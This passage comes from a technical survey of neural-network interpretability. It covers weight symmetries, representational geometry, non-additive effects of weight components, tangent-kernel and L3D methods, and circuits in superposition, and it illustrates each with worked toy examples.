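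*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) extends Sussmann's test for minimality to networks with several outputs. A tanh network fails the test if a neuron's output weights are all zero, if a neuron's input weights are all zero, which makes it constant, or if two neurons have equal or exactly opposite input weights and biases. In each case, one can remove a neuron or merge two, and adjust the remaining weights so that the network still computes the same function.

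An overparameterised network has more neurons than its function needs, so it is not minimal and the theorem does not apply. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that adding one neuron per layer to a minimal tanh network joins its separate reordered copies into a single connected set. The spare neuron lets the other neurons change roles gradually while the function stays the same. While its output weight is zero, its input weights can change freely until they match those of neuron 1. Neuron 1's output weight can then be transferred gradually to the spare neuron, which frees neuron 1 to take over the role of neuron 2.

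A trained network is unlikely to contain two exactly equal neurons, so the theorem may strictly apply to it, but nearly equal neurons make the theorem little help in practice. If two tanh neurons have input weights 1 and 1.001, changing their output weights from (5, −2) to (1, 2) changes the output by less than 0.002 for any input. Behaviour measured with ordinary precision therefore doesn't determine the weights, even though the exact function does.

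ReLU networks are harder to classify because they can have what the survey by Zhao and colleagues calls "hidden" symmetries, which go beyond reordering and scaling. For example, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x both when (a, b) = (0, 0) and when (a, b) = (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. For architectures in which every layer is wider than the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. In experiments, the chance that a network had no hidden symmetries rose with width and fell with depth.

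### Similar functions with different activations

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out how symmetries affect activations in networks with one hidden layer. It describes the activations by their representational geometry, the dot products between the hidden activation vectors of every pair of inputs. A large dot product means that the two inputs produce similar patterns of activity. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often compare these geometries to judge whether two systems compute similarly.

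However complicated the change in the weights, its effect on the hidden activations reduces to three operations and their reverses. Adding a neuron that cancels out introduces a new feature. Splitting a neuron duplicates a feature, and rescaling or flipping a neuron multiplies its feature by a number. (A feature here is one neuron's list of activations across the inputs.)

Theiss and colleagues use the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 to determine what these operations cannot change. The identity splits each neuron into a bend, located where z = 0, and a straight line. The bend's strength is the neuron's output weight times the length of its vector of input weights and bias. For a·ReLU(wx) with positive w, the strength is aw. If several neurons bend in the same place, their strengths add. Two ReLU networks are equivalent under the symmetries exactly when they have the same total bend in every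 place and the same leftover linear function.

The geometry then splits into an essential part and an auxiliary part. The essential part comes from neurons at places where the total bend is not zero, and every equivalent network must have at least one neuron for each such place. The auxiliary part comes from all other neurons, whose bends cancel or are absent. Scaling can give each contribution any positive weight, so the auxiliary part can far outweigh the essential part.

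Their main illustration is XOR, with inputs of ±1 and a positive output when the two signs differ. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These fell into six types in two families. Networks in one family depend only on x₂ − x₁, and those in the other only on x₁ + x₂. One member of each family, rescaled to give whole numbers, is:

Difference network: y = 4·ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v + 1) + 1, with v = (x₂ − x₁)/2

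Sum network: y = 2·ReLU(u + 1) − 4·ReLU(u) − 1, with u = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Both give −1 for equal signs and 1 for different signs. They are still different functions, since on (3, −1) the difference network gives 1 and the sum network −1. Now add a third neuron to the difference network, with activation 3·ReLU(u + 1) and output weight 0. The enlarged network computes exactly the same function as before. With the four inputs labelled P = (−1, −1), Q = (1, −1), R = (−1, 1) and S = (1, 1), the dot products are:

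| Network | P·Q | P·R | P·S | Q·R | Q·S | R·S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference network | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference network with idle neuron | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

The geometries of the difference and sum networks are nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original difference network, but its geometry correlates at only 0.08 with that network's and at 0.99 with the sum network's. Matching networks by geometry would therefore pair the enlarged network with the sum network, which computes a different function.

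Theiss and colleagues prove that, among ReLU networks that compute the same function, the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference geometry grows with width until it reaches limits that are the same for every function. If the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as is normal with images, the limits are generally 1 and −1. For 100 such images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to come arbitrarily close to both limits. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that training produces idle neurons with large activations.

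Theiss and colleagues argue that a wide network can implement even a highly constrained function in many ways. A common argument holds that capable models should converge on similar representations because harder tasks have fewer solutions, but they reply that this concerns the function rather than its implementation. If models grow along with their tasks, the set of possible implementations need not shrink. Any convergence between trained models would then need a further explanation, such as training favoring some implementations over others.

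### What a preference for small weights can fix

One such tendency is towards small weights, because developers often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights during training. For a·ReLU(wx), all positive pairs (w, a) with aw = 6 compute the same function. The sum of squares is 37 at (1, 6) and (6, 1), 13 at (2, 3), and smallest, at 12, when w and a are both √6 (about 2.45), so the penalty selects that pair.

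Theiss and colleagues show that this selection often extends to the whole geometry. If a ReLU network has the smallest sum of squared weights among all equivalent networks of its width, under a certain condition its auxiliary part vanishes, because idle neurons add to the sum without contributing to the output. Each place where the function bends then contributes to the geometry in proportion to the total size of the bend there, so features with a larger effect on the function also have a larger effect on the geometry of the activations.

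The condition is that neurons at the essential places can supply the leftover linear function without neurons elsewhere. A network that computes y = x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does not meet this condition, because its two bends cancel and leave no essential places. The geometry is unique only if there is also just one way to divide each total bend between neurons facing in opposite directions. All six types of XOR network meet both conditions, so for each type the smallest weights give the same geometry at any width.

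Penalising the size of the activations instead of the input weights gives similar results, but it can fail when a neuron outputs zero on all the chosen inputs. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. Its input weights can grow without limit while its output weight shrinks towards zero, and the penalty keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

These theorems apply to an exact minimum, which a trained network may not reach, and they cover only one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is complete, and they leave out the additional freedom between the layers of a deep network.

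### The same neurons in different training runs

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually learn similar features but assign them to different neurons. Bürgin and colleagues ask when a network's design can make the assignment consistent. In their analysis, each neuron has some weights that training cannot change, and the same feature can require larger trained weights in one neuron than in another. If training favours small weights, each feature should end up in the neuron where it requires the smallest trained weights.

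They illustrate this with four inputs, (s, εs, t, εt), which vary in only two independent ways, s and t, with ε a small number. Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. Either neuron could respond to t, but with ε = 0.1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 10 to respond as strongly as neuron 2 does with a weight of 1. The two neurons can represent the same functions, but exchanging their roles requires much larger weights.

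The effect depends on the data as well as the design. When the inputs vary in a single direction, many neurons in a wide layer have fixed weights that are almost indistinguishable on the data, so swapping those neurons makes little difference. Random fixed weights keep the neurons distinguishable, even in wide layers, when the inputs vary in many directions.

The theory treats one layer at a time and assumes that its inputs lie in a linear subspace. For ReLU, the data must also contain enough pairs of an input and its negative. The main results on the penalty for swapping neurons apply when the fixed weights are large compared with the trained part. Stabilizing neurons this way can limit what the network can approximate. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network dominated by fixed weights stays close to its random features and cannot approximate certain functions well. Ordinary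 networks have no such fixed weights, so nothing in their design gives neuron 17 the same role in two training runs.

### Final layers that agree up to a linear map

Under different assumptions, a model's behaviour restricts its activations more tightly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two language models that produce the same next-token scores. Each computes them by multiplying its final hidden state by a readout matrix. If both models' hidden states have d coordinates, the hidden states of one model span all d dimensions, and both readout matrices have rank d, then a single invertible linear map turns every final hidden state of one model into the corresponding state of the other. If the readouts also have biases, the map may include a constant shift, which makes it affine.

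A readout of rank d loses no information about the hidden state, so each model's hidden state is a linear function of the scores. Since the two models produce the same scores, their hidden states are also linear functions of each other. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, where nearly equal scores give nearly matching hidden states, with an error that depends on how close the readout is to having rank below d.

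The XOR results are consistent with this theorem because the XOR networks do not meet its rank condition. They have two or three hidden neurons but only one output, so their readouts have rank 1 and the output loses information about the hidden activations. An idle neuron, which has output weight 0, always violates the condition. A language model normally has many more possible tokens than hidden coordinates, so its final layer plausibly meets the condition. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

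When an invertible linear map relates the activations of two equivalent models, their geometry can still differ, since stretching one coordinate changes the dot products. Probes are small models trained to predict some property from activations, and Lee and Kondor conclude that such a map affects only some of them. A linear probe can make the same predictions after the map if its weights are adjusted. So can a quadratic probe that may use every product of coordinates. But a probe restricted to a few coordinates, or to a few products of them, can work in one model and fail in its equivalent. Lee and Kondor confirmed this experimentally for sparse quadratic probes.

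### Why activation methods are affected

Lee and Kondor argue that symmetries matter for studying the activations of one particular network as well as its weights, because choosing one network does not make its coordinates part of the information it represents. A method whose results depend on those coordinates may describe the coordinates instead of the computation.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden neurons of an MLP is one such method. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the same relative error in reconstructing that neuron now adds 100 times as much to the squared error. Training would therefore push the autoencoder to reconstruct this neuron more accurately, and others that matter equally to the output less accurately. Principal component analysis has the same weakness.

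The choice among equivalent weights affects some interventions more than others. Adding 1 to the hidden activation of a·ReLU(wx) when x = 1 raises the output by 6, 3 or 1 at the three settings in the first table. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 6 in every case, so rescaling does not change the effect of this kind of ablation, but duplicating a neuron can. For example, neuron 2 of the toy network can be replaced by two neurons with output weights 10 and −7. Zeroing the one with weight 10 then changes the output on input B from 3 to −7, whereas zeroing both gives 0, as removing the original neuron would.

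The problem is smaller for methods that use only the inputs and outputs of blocks. The symmetries of an MLP's hidden layer leave the block's input and output unchanged, so they do not affect a transcoder's training data. Similarly, changes of basis inside an attention head alter its queries, keys and values but not its output. Features found in hidden-layer activations, queries, keys or values therefore need more caution than features found in a block's output.

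### Which weight quantities are safe to read

A quantity computed from the weights describes the function only if it stays the same under the network's symmetries. Single weights generally change under these symmetries, but certain products and sums of weights do not.

| Change of the weights | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Each neuron's position | The collection of neurons and their weights |
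| Scaling a ReLU neuron | Input weights, output weights, activation | Each input weight times each output weight |
| Flipping a tanh neuron | Signs of its weights and activation | Each input weight times each output weight |
| Splitting a neuron into copies | Output weight of each copy | Sum of the copies' output weights |
| Changing the query-key basis | Queries, keys and both matrices | W_Q·W_Kᵀ and the attention scores |
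| Changing the value-output basis | Values and both matrices | W_V·W_O and the head's output |

An interpreter can therefore multiply the weights along a path from an input through a neuron to an output, and compare these products between neurons. In the toy network, the product is 2 × 1 = 2 for the path from x₁ through neuron 1, and 1 × 3 = 3 for the path from x₂ through neuron 2. Rescaling either neuron leaves both products unchanged. If the layer contains duplicate neurons, the interpreter should first add the products over all copies. For ReLU neurons that face in opposite directions, the total bend and the leftover linear function are the same across equivalent sets of weights. In attention, the interpreter should read the query-key and value-output product matrices, since each of the four separate matrices depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

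The same caution applies to a circuit defined as a vector in parameter space. The vectors (1, 6) and (2, 3) describe the same neuron, but their lengths are about 6.1 and 3.6, so the length of a parameter component doesn't measure its importance. Deleting the whole neuron has the same effect on the network in both cases.

A quantity can pass this test without fully describing what the network does. A path product gives the effect of an input on an output only while the neuron on that path is active. Whether the neuron is active depends on all its inputs together, so the products alone do not show the effect of removing some of the weights.

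## Why the effects of weight components do not simply add

When several vectors in parameter space add up to the weights of a single linear layer, the functions they compute add up to the layer's function. If the weight matrix is A + B, the output on an input x is Ax + Bx. In a network with a second layer, the functions generally do not add, because the second layer's weights multiply the first layer's output.

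### Cross terms

Take a network with two linear layers and no nonlinear function between them. A researcher splits its weights into component A, with matrices A₁ and A₂ in the first and second layers, and component B, with B₁ and B₂. The network computes

(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁)x = A₂A₁x + B₂B₁x + A₂B₁x + B₂A₁x

The first two terms are what each component would compute alone. The other two are cross terms, in which one component's second layer acts on the output of the other's first layer.

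If each matrix is a single number, with A₁ = 3, A₂ = 2, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, the network multiplies its input by (2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 12. Component A alone would multiply it by 2·3 = 6 and component B alone by 1·1 = 1, which add up to 7. The remaining 5 comes from the cross terms, A₂B₁ = 2 and B₂A₁ = 3.

Component B's contribution is then unclear. Alone, B gives a multiplier of 1, but deleting it from the full network lowers the multiplier from 12 to 6. Deleting A lowers it from 12 to 1. The two deletions therefore have effects of 6 and 11, which add up to 17, more than the full network's multiplier of 12.

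Depth makes this worse, because with n components and L layers the expansion has nᴸ products, and only n of them use the same component in every layer. For ten components and four layers, that is 10 products out of 10,000.

### When the cross terms vanish

The term A₂B₁ is zero if A₂ maps every hidden vector that B₁ can produce to zero. These vectors form a subspace of the hidden activation space, so the circuits' effects add if each circuit's second layer maps the other circuit's subspace to zero. Suppose the network above has two hidden neurons instead of one. A₁ writes 3x to the first and B₁ writes x to the second, while A₂ doubles the first and B₂ copies the second. The output is now 6x + x = 7x, the sum of the two circuits' separate outputs.

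The two subspaces do not have to be at right angles. If A₁ writes 3x along (1, 0) and B₁ writes x along (1, 1), the hidden vector is (4x, x). A₂ can still exclude B₁'s contribution by computing 2(h₁ − h₂) = 6x, and B₂ can exclude A₁'s by reading h₂ = x.

In a linear network, separation in activations carries over to weights. Suppose a researcher has found two subspaces such that every hidden vector splits in exactly one way into a part from each. Let P_A be the matrix that keeps the first part and P_B the one that keeps the second. If the weight matrices are W₁ and W₂, the researcher can define A₁ = P_A·W₁ and A₂ = W₂·P_A, and B₁ and B₂ in the same way. The cross term A₂B₁ then contains the product P_A·P_B, which is zero, and B₂A₁ is zero for the same reason, so the outputs of the two components add up to exactly the network's output. This still holds after a change of basis in the hidden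 layer, because the resulting changes to A₂ and B₁ cancel in their product.

If the construction has more circuits than hidden dimensions, the circuits' subspaces overlap and superposition leaves some noise in the cross terms. However, the cross terms need to vanish only on the inputs that the researcher cares about, so two circuits can share hidden dimensions if they are never active together.

### ReLU and attention

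A ReLU between the layers can make the circuits interact even when the condition holds. Suppose that A writes along (1, 1) and B along (1, −1), that A₂ computes half the sum of the two hidden values, and that B₂ computes half their difference. A₂ and B₂ each output zero for the other circuit's direction. If A writes with strength 1 and B with strength 2, the hidden vector is (3, −1). Without the ReLU, the readouts are 1 and 2, which match those strengths. The ReLU changes the vector to (3, 0), and both readouts become 1.5. Deleting B's weights would then change A's readout from 1.5 to 1.

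When B has strength 0.5, the hidden vector is (1.5, 0.5). The ReLU doesn't change it, so A's readout is 1 with or without B. The two circuits interact only when B is strong enough to switch a neuron off. They would never interact if each had its own neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In a nonlinear layer, the interaction therefore also depends on how the subspaces align with the neurons.

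Attention adds further interactions. Its scores are products of queries and keys, so splitting the query and key matrices into two components gives four terms again, and the cross terms vanish only if each component's queries are orthogonal to the other's keys. Even then, each position's share of attention depends on all the scores, because a standard head exponentiates them and divides by the total. With two positions and equal scores, each share is ½. If component A adds 1.1 to the first score, the first share rises to about ¾. If B also adds 1.1 to the second score, both shares return to ½. Deleting B therefore raises the first position's share from ½ to about ¾, although A's contribution to the scores is unchanged.

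The head then multiplies these shares by the values. A component that affects only which positions the head attends to can therefore change how much of another component's value reaches the output.

### Small changes and the Jacobian

Interactions matter less when the changes to the weights are small. In the one-neuron network above, the first layer's weight is 4 and the second's is 3, so the multiplier is 12. Raising only the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the multiplier, and raising only the second by 0.1 adds 0.4. Raising both gives 4.1 × 3.1 = 12.71, an increase of 0.71, so the interaction is 0.01. If the changes are ten times smaller, the separate effects shrink tenfold and the interaction shrinks a hundredfold.

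The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. J(x), its value for input x, has a row for each output and a column for each parameter. For a small change τ of the original weights θ₀,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

This is the first-order approximation. Within it, effects always add, because J(x)(τ₁ + τ₂) = J(x)τ₁ + J(x)τ₂.

Even when the effects of two task vectors add, one vector can still affect inputs that belong to the other task. Weight disentanglement requires the task vector τ₂ to have no effect on inputs that belong to task 1. Liu and colleagues show that, to first order, this means J(x)τ₂ = 0 for every such input. This condition holds if the two tasks rely on entirely different internal features, and generally fails if they share any. They describe such complete specialisation as an ideal that rarely occurs in practice.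 As indirect evidence of specialisation, they point out that the columns of the weight matrices in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, are nearly all at right angles to one another. This is weak evidence, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal.

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) turns the condition into a measure of interference. The average squared change that τ₂ causes on task 1's inputs is, to first order, τ₂ᵀGτ₂, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over those inputs. Anyone who has G can calculate the interference of a new vector without the data.

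*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tests the first-order approximation for changes of realistic size, using CLIP models fine-tuned separately for eight image classification tasks. For one model, adding all eight task vectors to the original weights gave an average accuracy of 71.4%. Adding the same vectors to the model's first-order approximation gave only 57.1%, so the terms that the approximation leaves out improved accuracy. But the approximation kept more of its single-task accuracy when the vectors were combined, 81.9% compared with 76.5% for the real model. Fine-tuning the linearised model from the start raised its average accuracy to 76.5% and the share of single-task accuracy it kept to 85.4%. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of methods for combining models, attributes the interference in ordinary models to curvature introduced by standard fine-tuning.

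In the same experiments, interference depended on the size of the change. For pairs of tasks, the researchers counted how often adding the second vector altered the model's predictions on the first task. This was rare near the original weights but common once they scaled both vectors beyond their normal length. Pretraining also mattered. When they started from random weights, single-task accuracy averaged 48.5%, but adding the vectors together reduced it to 5.5%, about the level of guessing. The architecture alone therefore does not prevent different weight changes from interfering with each other.

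### Data patterns and weight directions

The Jacobian also links descriptions in terms of activations, which concern particular inputs, with directions in parameter space. For a network with one output and P parameters, stacking the rows J(x) for N inputs gives an N×P matrix J. The N×N matrix JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, contains the dot products between the output's gradients at each pair of inputs. The P×P matrix JᵀJ contains the dot products between the columns of J for each pair of parameters.

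For the toy network from the first section, the gradients of the output on inputs A and B are

J(A) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0),  J(B) = (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 1)

The dot product of J(A) and J(B) is 0, so JJᵀ is a 2×2 matrix with 5 and 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ are (1, 0), meaning "A but not B", with eigenvalue 5, and (0, 1), meaning "B but not A", with eigenvalue 10. The 6×6 matrix JᵀJ has the same two nonzero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors are J(A), which involves only neuron 1's weights, and J(B), which involves only neuron 2's.

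This pairing holds for any network. If JJᵀu = λu, then multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJv = λv, where v = Jᵀu, so v is an eigenvector of the parameter matrix with the same eigenvalue. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to study the eigenvalues of a huge parameter matrix through a much smaller matrix over samples. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) identifies this smaller matrix as essentially the neural tangent kernel.

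A small step ε along v changes the outputs by εJv = ελu, so u lists how strongly each input responds to the step. To first order, the step does not affect inputs where u is zero, so a data pattern confined to one task's inputs is paired with a weight direction that affects only that task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* looks for such patterns in a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite images, with photographs of cars for comparison. The patterns the model used for its new task were concentrated on the satellite images.

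Eigenvectors are not always circuits. Adding input C = (2, 3), on which both neurons of the toy network fire, gives a third gradient, (2, 3, 6, 9, 1, 1). The largest eigenvalue is now about 138, and its data pattern is roughly (0.03, 0.21, 0.98), mostly C with some B. The paired weight direction includes all six weights. Without any change to the network, one extra input has replaced a direction that isolated one neuron with one that mixes both. Eigenvectors may also fail to match circuits because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues must be orthogonal, while circuits need not be.

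### Features in the empirical tangent kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examines whether the leading data patterns match features that a trained network is known to use. Lin has a theoretical reason to expect a match. If the weights barely move during training, the kernel at the start determines the function the network learns under squared error. Weights usually move too far for that, so Lin relies on a conjecture that the kernel at the end of training, called the empirical kernel, still approximately describes the learned function. If it does, and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

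One test used small networks trained to reproduce 50 input features through a hidden layer of 10 or 40 neurons. Each feature counted 20% less in the loss than the one before. In every case the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, and another drop marked the number of features that the network could reconstruct well. When Lin weighted the kernel by importance as the theory prescribes, the leading eigenvectors matched only the most important features. With a weaker weighting they matched all 50 nearly one to one, whether or not the features were in superposition. But Lin chose that weighting by comparing the results of several values with the known features, which would not be possible when the features are unknown.

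Another network, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 29). Earlier work had shown that networks of this kind represent the numbers as waves, such as cos(2πka/29), with 14 frequencies k. Around the 90th pass through the training data, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped from 0% to 100%, well after the network had memorised its training pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

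The kernel of the trained network had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. Each group has the size expected for two families of waves with 14 frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The first group came from the first layer's weights and contained the waves in a and in b. Single eigenvectors were mixtures of waves, and Lin had to separate them by finding combinations that changed as little as possible between neighbouring numbers. This method requires knowing in advance that the inputs have an order. The first group was also present before training, so it cannot be evidence of what the network learned.

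The second group is more informative. Its eigenvalues rose at the moment of grokking, and its eigenvectors approximately contained waves in a + b and a − b, which the network needs to compute the sum. The eigenvectors had been moving towards these waves for some time before grokking.

Lin measures each match by the cosine similarity between an eigenvector and a feature's values across the inputs, so the evidence is correlational. Moving the weights along the paired directions and checking which outputs change would be a stronger test.

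### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that searches for directions in parameter space without requiring them to be orthogonal. It assumes that each input uses only a few circuits, so most directions have no effect on the network's output for that input.

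L3D first computes a gradient for each input. It runs the network on that input and on a second, random input, and measures the distance between the two outputs. It then holds the second output fixed and calculates how the distance would change with each weight. In the toy network, input A has output 2 and input B has output 3, and the distance is half the squared difference. With B as the second input, the gradient for A is (2 − 3)·J(A) = (−1, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0). With A as the second input, the gradient for B is (3 − 2)·J(B) = J(B). Each gradient involves the weights of only one neuron.

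L3D then treats gradients roughly as a sparse autoencoder treats activations. One learned matrix turns each gradient into a list of scores, one per weight direction. The method keeps the largest 10% of the scores in a batch of inputs, sets the others to zero, and uses a second learned matrix to rebuild the gradients from the remaining scores. Training minimises the reconstruction error relative to the size of the original gradients. The columns of the second matrix are the weight directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. To limit the number of learned values, they require each direction to have low rank, so it reads and writes only a few combinations of activations in each layer.

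They tested L3D on small networks in which they knew what circuits to expect:

| Task of the network | Directions learned | Error | What each direction matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 features through 2 hidden neurons | 5 | 19% | One feature |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 features through 5 hidden neurons | 10 | 6.4% | One input feature |
| Square each of 5 numbers, with 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% | One input and its square |

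The network that computes weighted sums is the most relevant of these to circuits in weights, because all its input features share some output weights. L3D still separated the features, and multiplying the weights along each direction's main path gave values that correlated closely with the coefficients of the sums (r² = 0.92). In another test, 30 features became active in groups of five, and L3D used six of its eight available directions, one for each group. The error for squaring is probably high because keeping 10% of the scores from five directions leaves an average of half a direction per input.

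Chrisman and colleagues then moved the weights along one direction at a time and recorded the outputs on 1,000 inputs. In the network that reproduces five features, the output for the matching feature changed most, and outputs for features that overlap with it in the hidden layer changed slightly. A large enough step switched the feature off. In the squaring network, each direction also mainly changed its own output. Long steps began to affect other outputs, but much less than the intended one, and two directions interacted little when the weights were moved along both at once. These inputs had few active features at a time, so the tests provide weaker evidence about inputs that need many circuits together.

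The evidence from real models is more limited. The researchers learned 100 directions for one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, with an error of 40%. Many directions seemed to have a recognisable role. One had its strongest effect after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where the next word is "you". In a block of MobileNet, an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the directions were never used and many others were hard to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds. The researchers judged these directions by the inputs and outputs with the largest gradients, so the results do not show whether a sizeable step along the "Once upon" direction would leave the model's predictions for other phrases unchanged.

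### Small steps and full removal

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on a weight. Consider g = w₁w₂w₃, which could be the product of the weights along a path through three layers, with (w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1, 2, 4). The derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two, so the gradient is (8, 4, 2), which is largest for the smallest weight. Yet deleting any one of the weights reduces g from 8 to 0.

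As with the single neuron in the previous section, rescaling changes the scores too. The weights (2, 2, 2) give the same product but the gradient (4, 4, 4). A partial remedy is to multiply each weight by its derivative, which gives 8 for every weight in both cases. This correctly predicts the effect of deleting any single weight, but it fails for several at once:

| Change to the weights (1, 2, 4) | First-order estimate of g | Actual g |
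|---|---|---|
| Raise all three by 1% | 8.24 | 8.242 |
| Delete w₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Delete w₁ and w₂ | −8 | 0 |
| Halve all three | −4 | 1 |
| Delete all three | −16 | 0 |

A circuit that runs through several layers has weights in each of them, so deleting it is like the last row of the table.

Nonlinear functions cause errors in gradient estimates even for single weights. On input (3, 2), the toy network's neuron 2 receives −3 + 2 = −1 and is off, so the gradient for all its weights is zero. The output, 4, comes from neuron 1 alone. But deleting neuron 2's weight of −1 from x₁ would switch the neuron on with an activation of 2 and raise the output to 10. The gradient misses this weight's effect, which is to keep the neuron off.

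The success of task vectors is therefore limited evidence about circuits inside a trained network. A task vector is usually a small change to the weights, whereas removing an existing circuit means subtracting its weights in full, which may be a far larger change, one for which the original Jacobian no longer applies.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that L3D relies on gradients to predict the effects of larger weight changes, and find it somewhat surprising that gradients do this as well as they do. They suspect the reason is that overparameterisation makes networks degenerate, so a step in the weights can change one computation without affecting the others. They warn that a training method that packed circuits more tightly into the weights could remove this advantage.

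## Circuits that share neurons and weights

When a network computes with more features than it has neurons, its circuits have to share neurons, and usually weights as well. In the toy network from the first section, each circuit had its own neuron and three weights, so deleting one circuit left the other's contribution intact. Circuits that share neurons or weights can at best be nearly separable, and how close they come depends on how many circuits the network holds and how many are active at once.

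### Three circuits in a plane

Take again the three features in a plane, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−½, √3/2),  f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −½, so a readout of one feature picks up a false signal of −½ from each of the others. A ReLU removes this error only when the features occur one at a time.

No other choice of weights removes the false signal and still detects feature 1. A weight vector gives zero output for feature 2 only if it is perpendicular to f₂, and zero output for feature 3 only if it is perpendicular to f₃. Only (0, 0) satisfies both conditions, and it gives zero output for feature 1 too.

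Now suppose that a 2×2 weight matrix has to pass on all three features. One way to build it is to add up three matrices, each of which reads one feature and writes it back along the same direction. Written as vectors of four weights, they are

C₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0),  C₂ = (¼, −√3/4, −√3/4, ¾),  C₃ = (¼, √3/4, √3/4, ¾)

Their sum is (1.5, 0, 0, 1.5), which multiplies every activation vector by 1.5. The three features are linearly dependent, since f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, but the three weight vectors are linearly independent. This is possible because parameter space has four dimensions here and the plane has only two.

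The circuits are independent but not separable. Subtracting the first circuit, C₁, lowers the readout of feature 1 by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 by a sixth, from 1.5 to 1.25.

Overlaps can be much smaller in wide layers. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. But the false signals accumulate, so 100 active features would together produce an error of around 0.1.

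### Fitting many small networks into one

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, described networks of width d that can emulate logic circuits of width about d^1.5, so a network with 100 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit roughly 1,000 gates wide. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. Their post now carries a notice that some of the mathematics was wrong, because noise that stays small in one layer grows too fast over several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs the construction.

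Each circuit is a small network with d neurons per layer, and the large network has D per layer. If, for example, d = 10 and D = 10,000, then 1,000 circuits would fit if each had its own neurons. To fit 4,000, the construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons in the large network, say five, chosen so that two neurons from different circuits never share more than one. Each neuron in the large network then serves about 20 circuits. A circuit recovers the value of one of its neurons by averaging the five copies, so if another circuit adds 1 to a shared copy, the average is off by only 0.2.

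From the second layer on, the large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit. Each term averages the copies that hold the circuit's activations, multiplies the result by the circuit's small weight matrix, and writes the products to the circuit's copies in the next layer. Cross terms between circuits become noise.

Most of the noise reaches active circuits through inactive ones. In the first layer, active circuits leak some signal into inactive circuits that share their neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the matrix, so they process the leaked signal and can pass it back to the active circuits in the second layer. Only a few circuits are active on any input, but thousands of inactive ones can return noise. The construction uses ReLU to block most of this noise, assuming that a small disturbance to an inactive circuit leaves the inputs of its neurons below zero, so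 that they output nothing. Noise then gets through only at neurons that an active circuit is using.

The average error in an active circuit, relative to the signal, is roughly √(zTd²/D²), where T is the number of circuits and z is the number active at once. For T = 4,000 and z = 2 this gives √0.008, or about 9%, leaving out constant factors and a slow growth with depth. Keeping the error small in every circuit on every input, rather than just on average, requires T to stay below about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

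| Use of a layer with D = 10,000, d = 10, z = 2 | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Circuits with their own neurons | 1,000 |
| Circuits in superposition | 250,000 |
| Ten-dimensional features that the layer only stores | 10²⁶ |

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can compute grows only with the square of its width. A layer of width D in the large network has D² weights, and a layer of width d in a circuit has d², so D²/d² circuits would together have as many weights as the large network. The number of parameters therefore limits how many circuits fit more than the number of neurons does.

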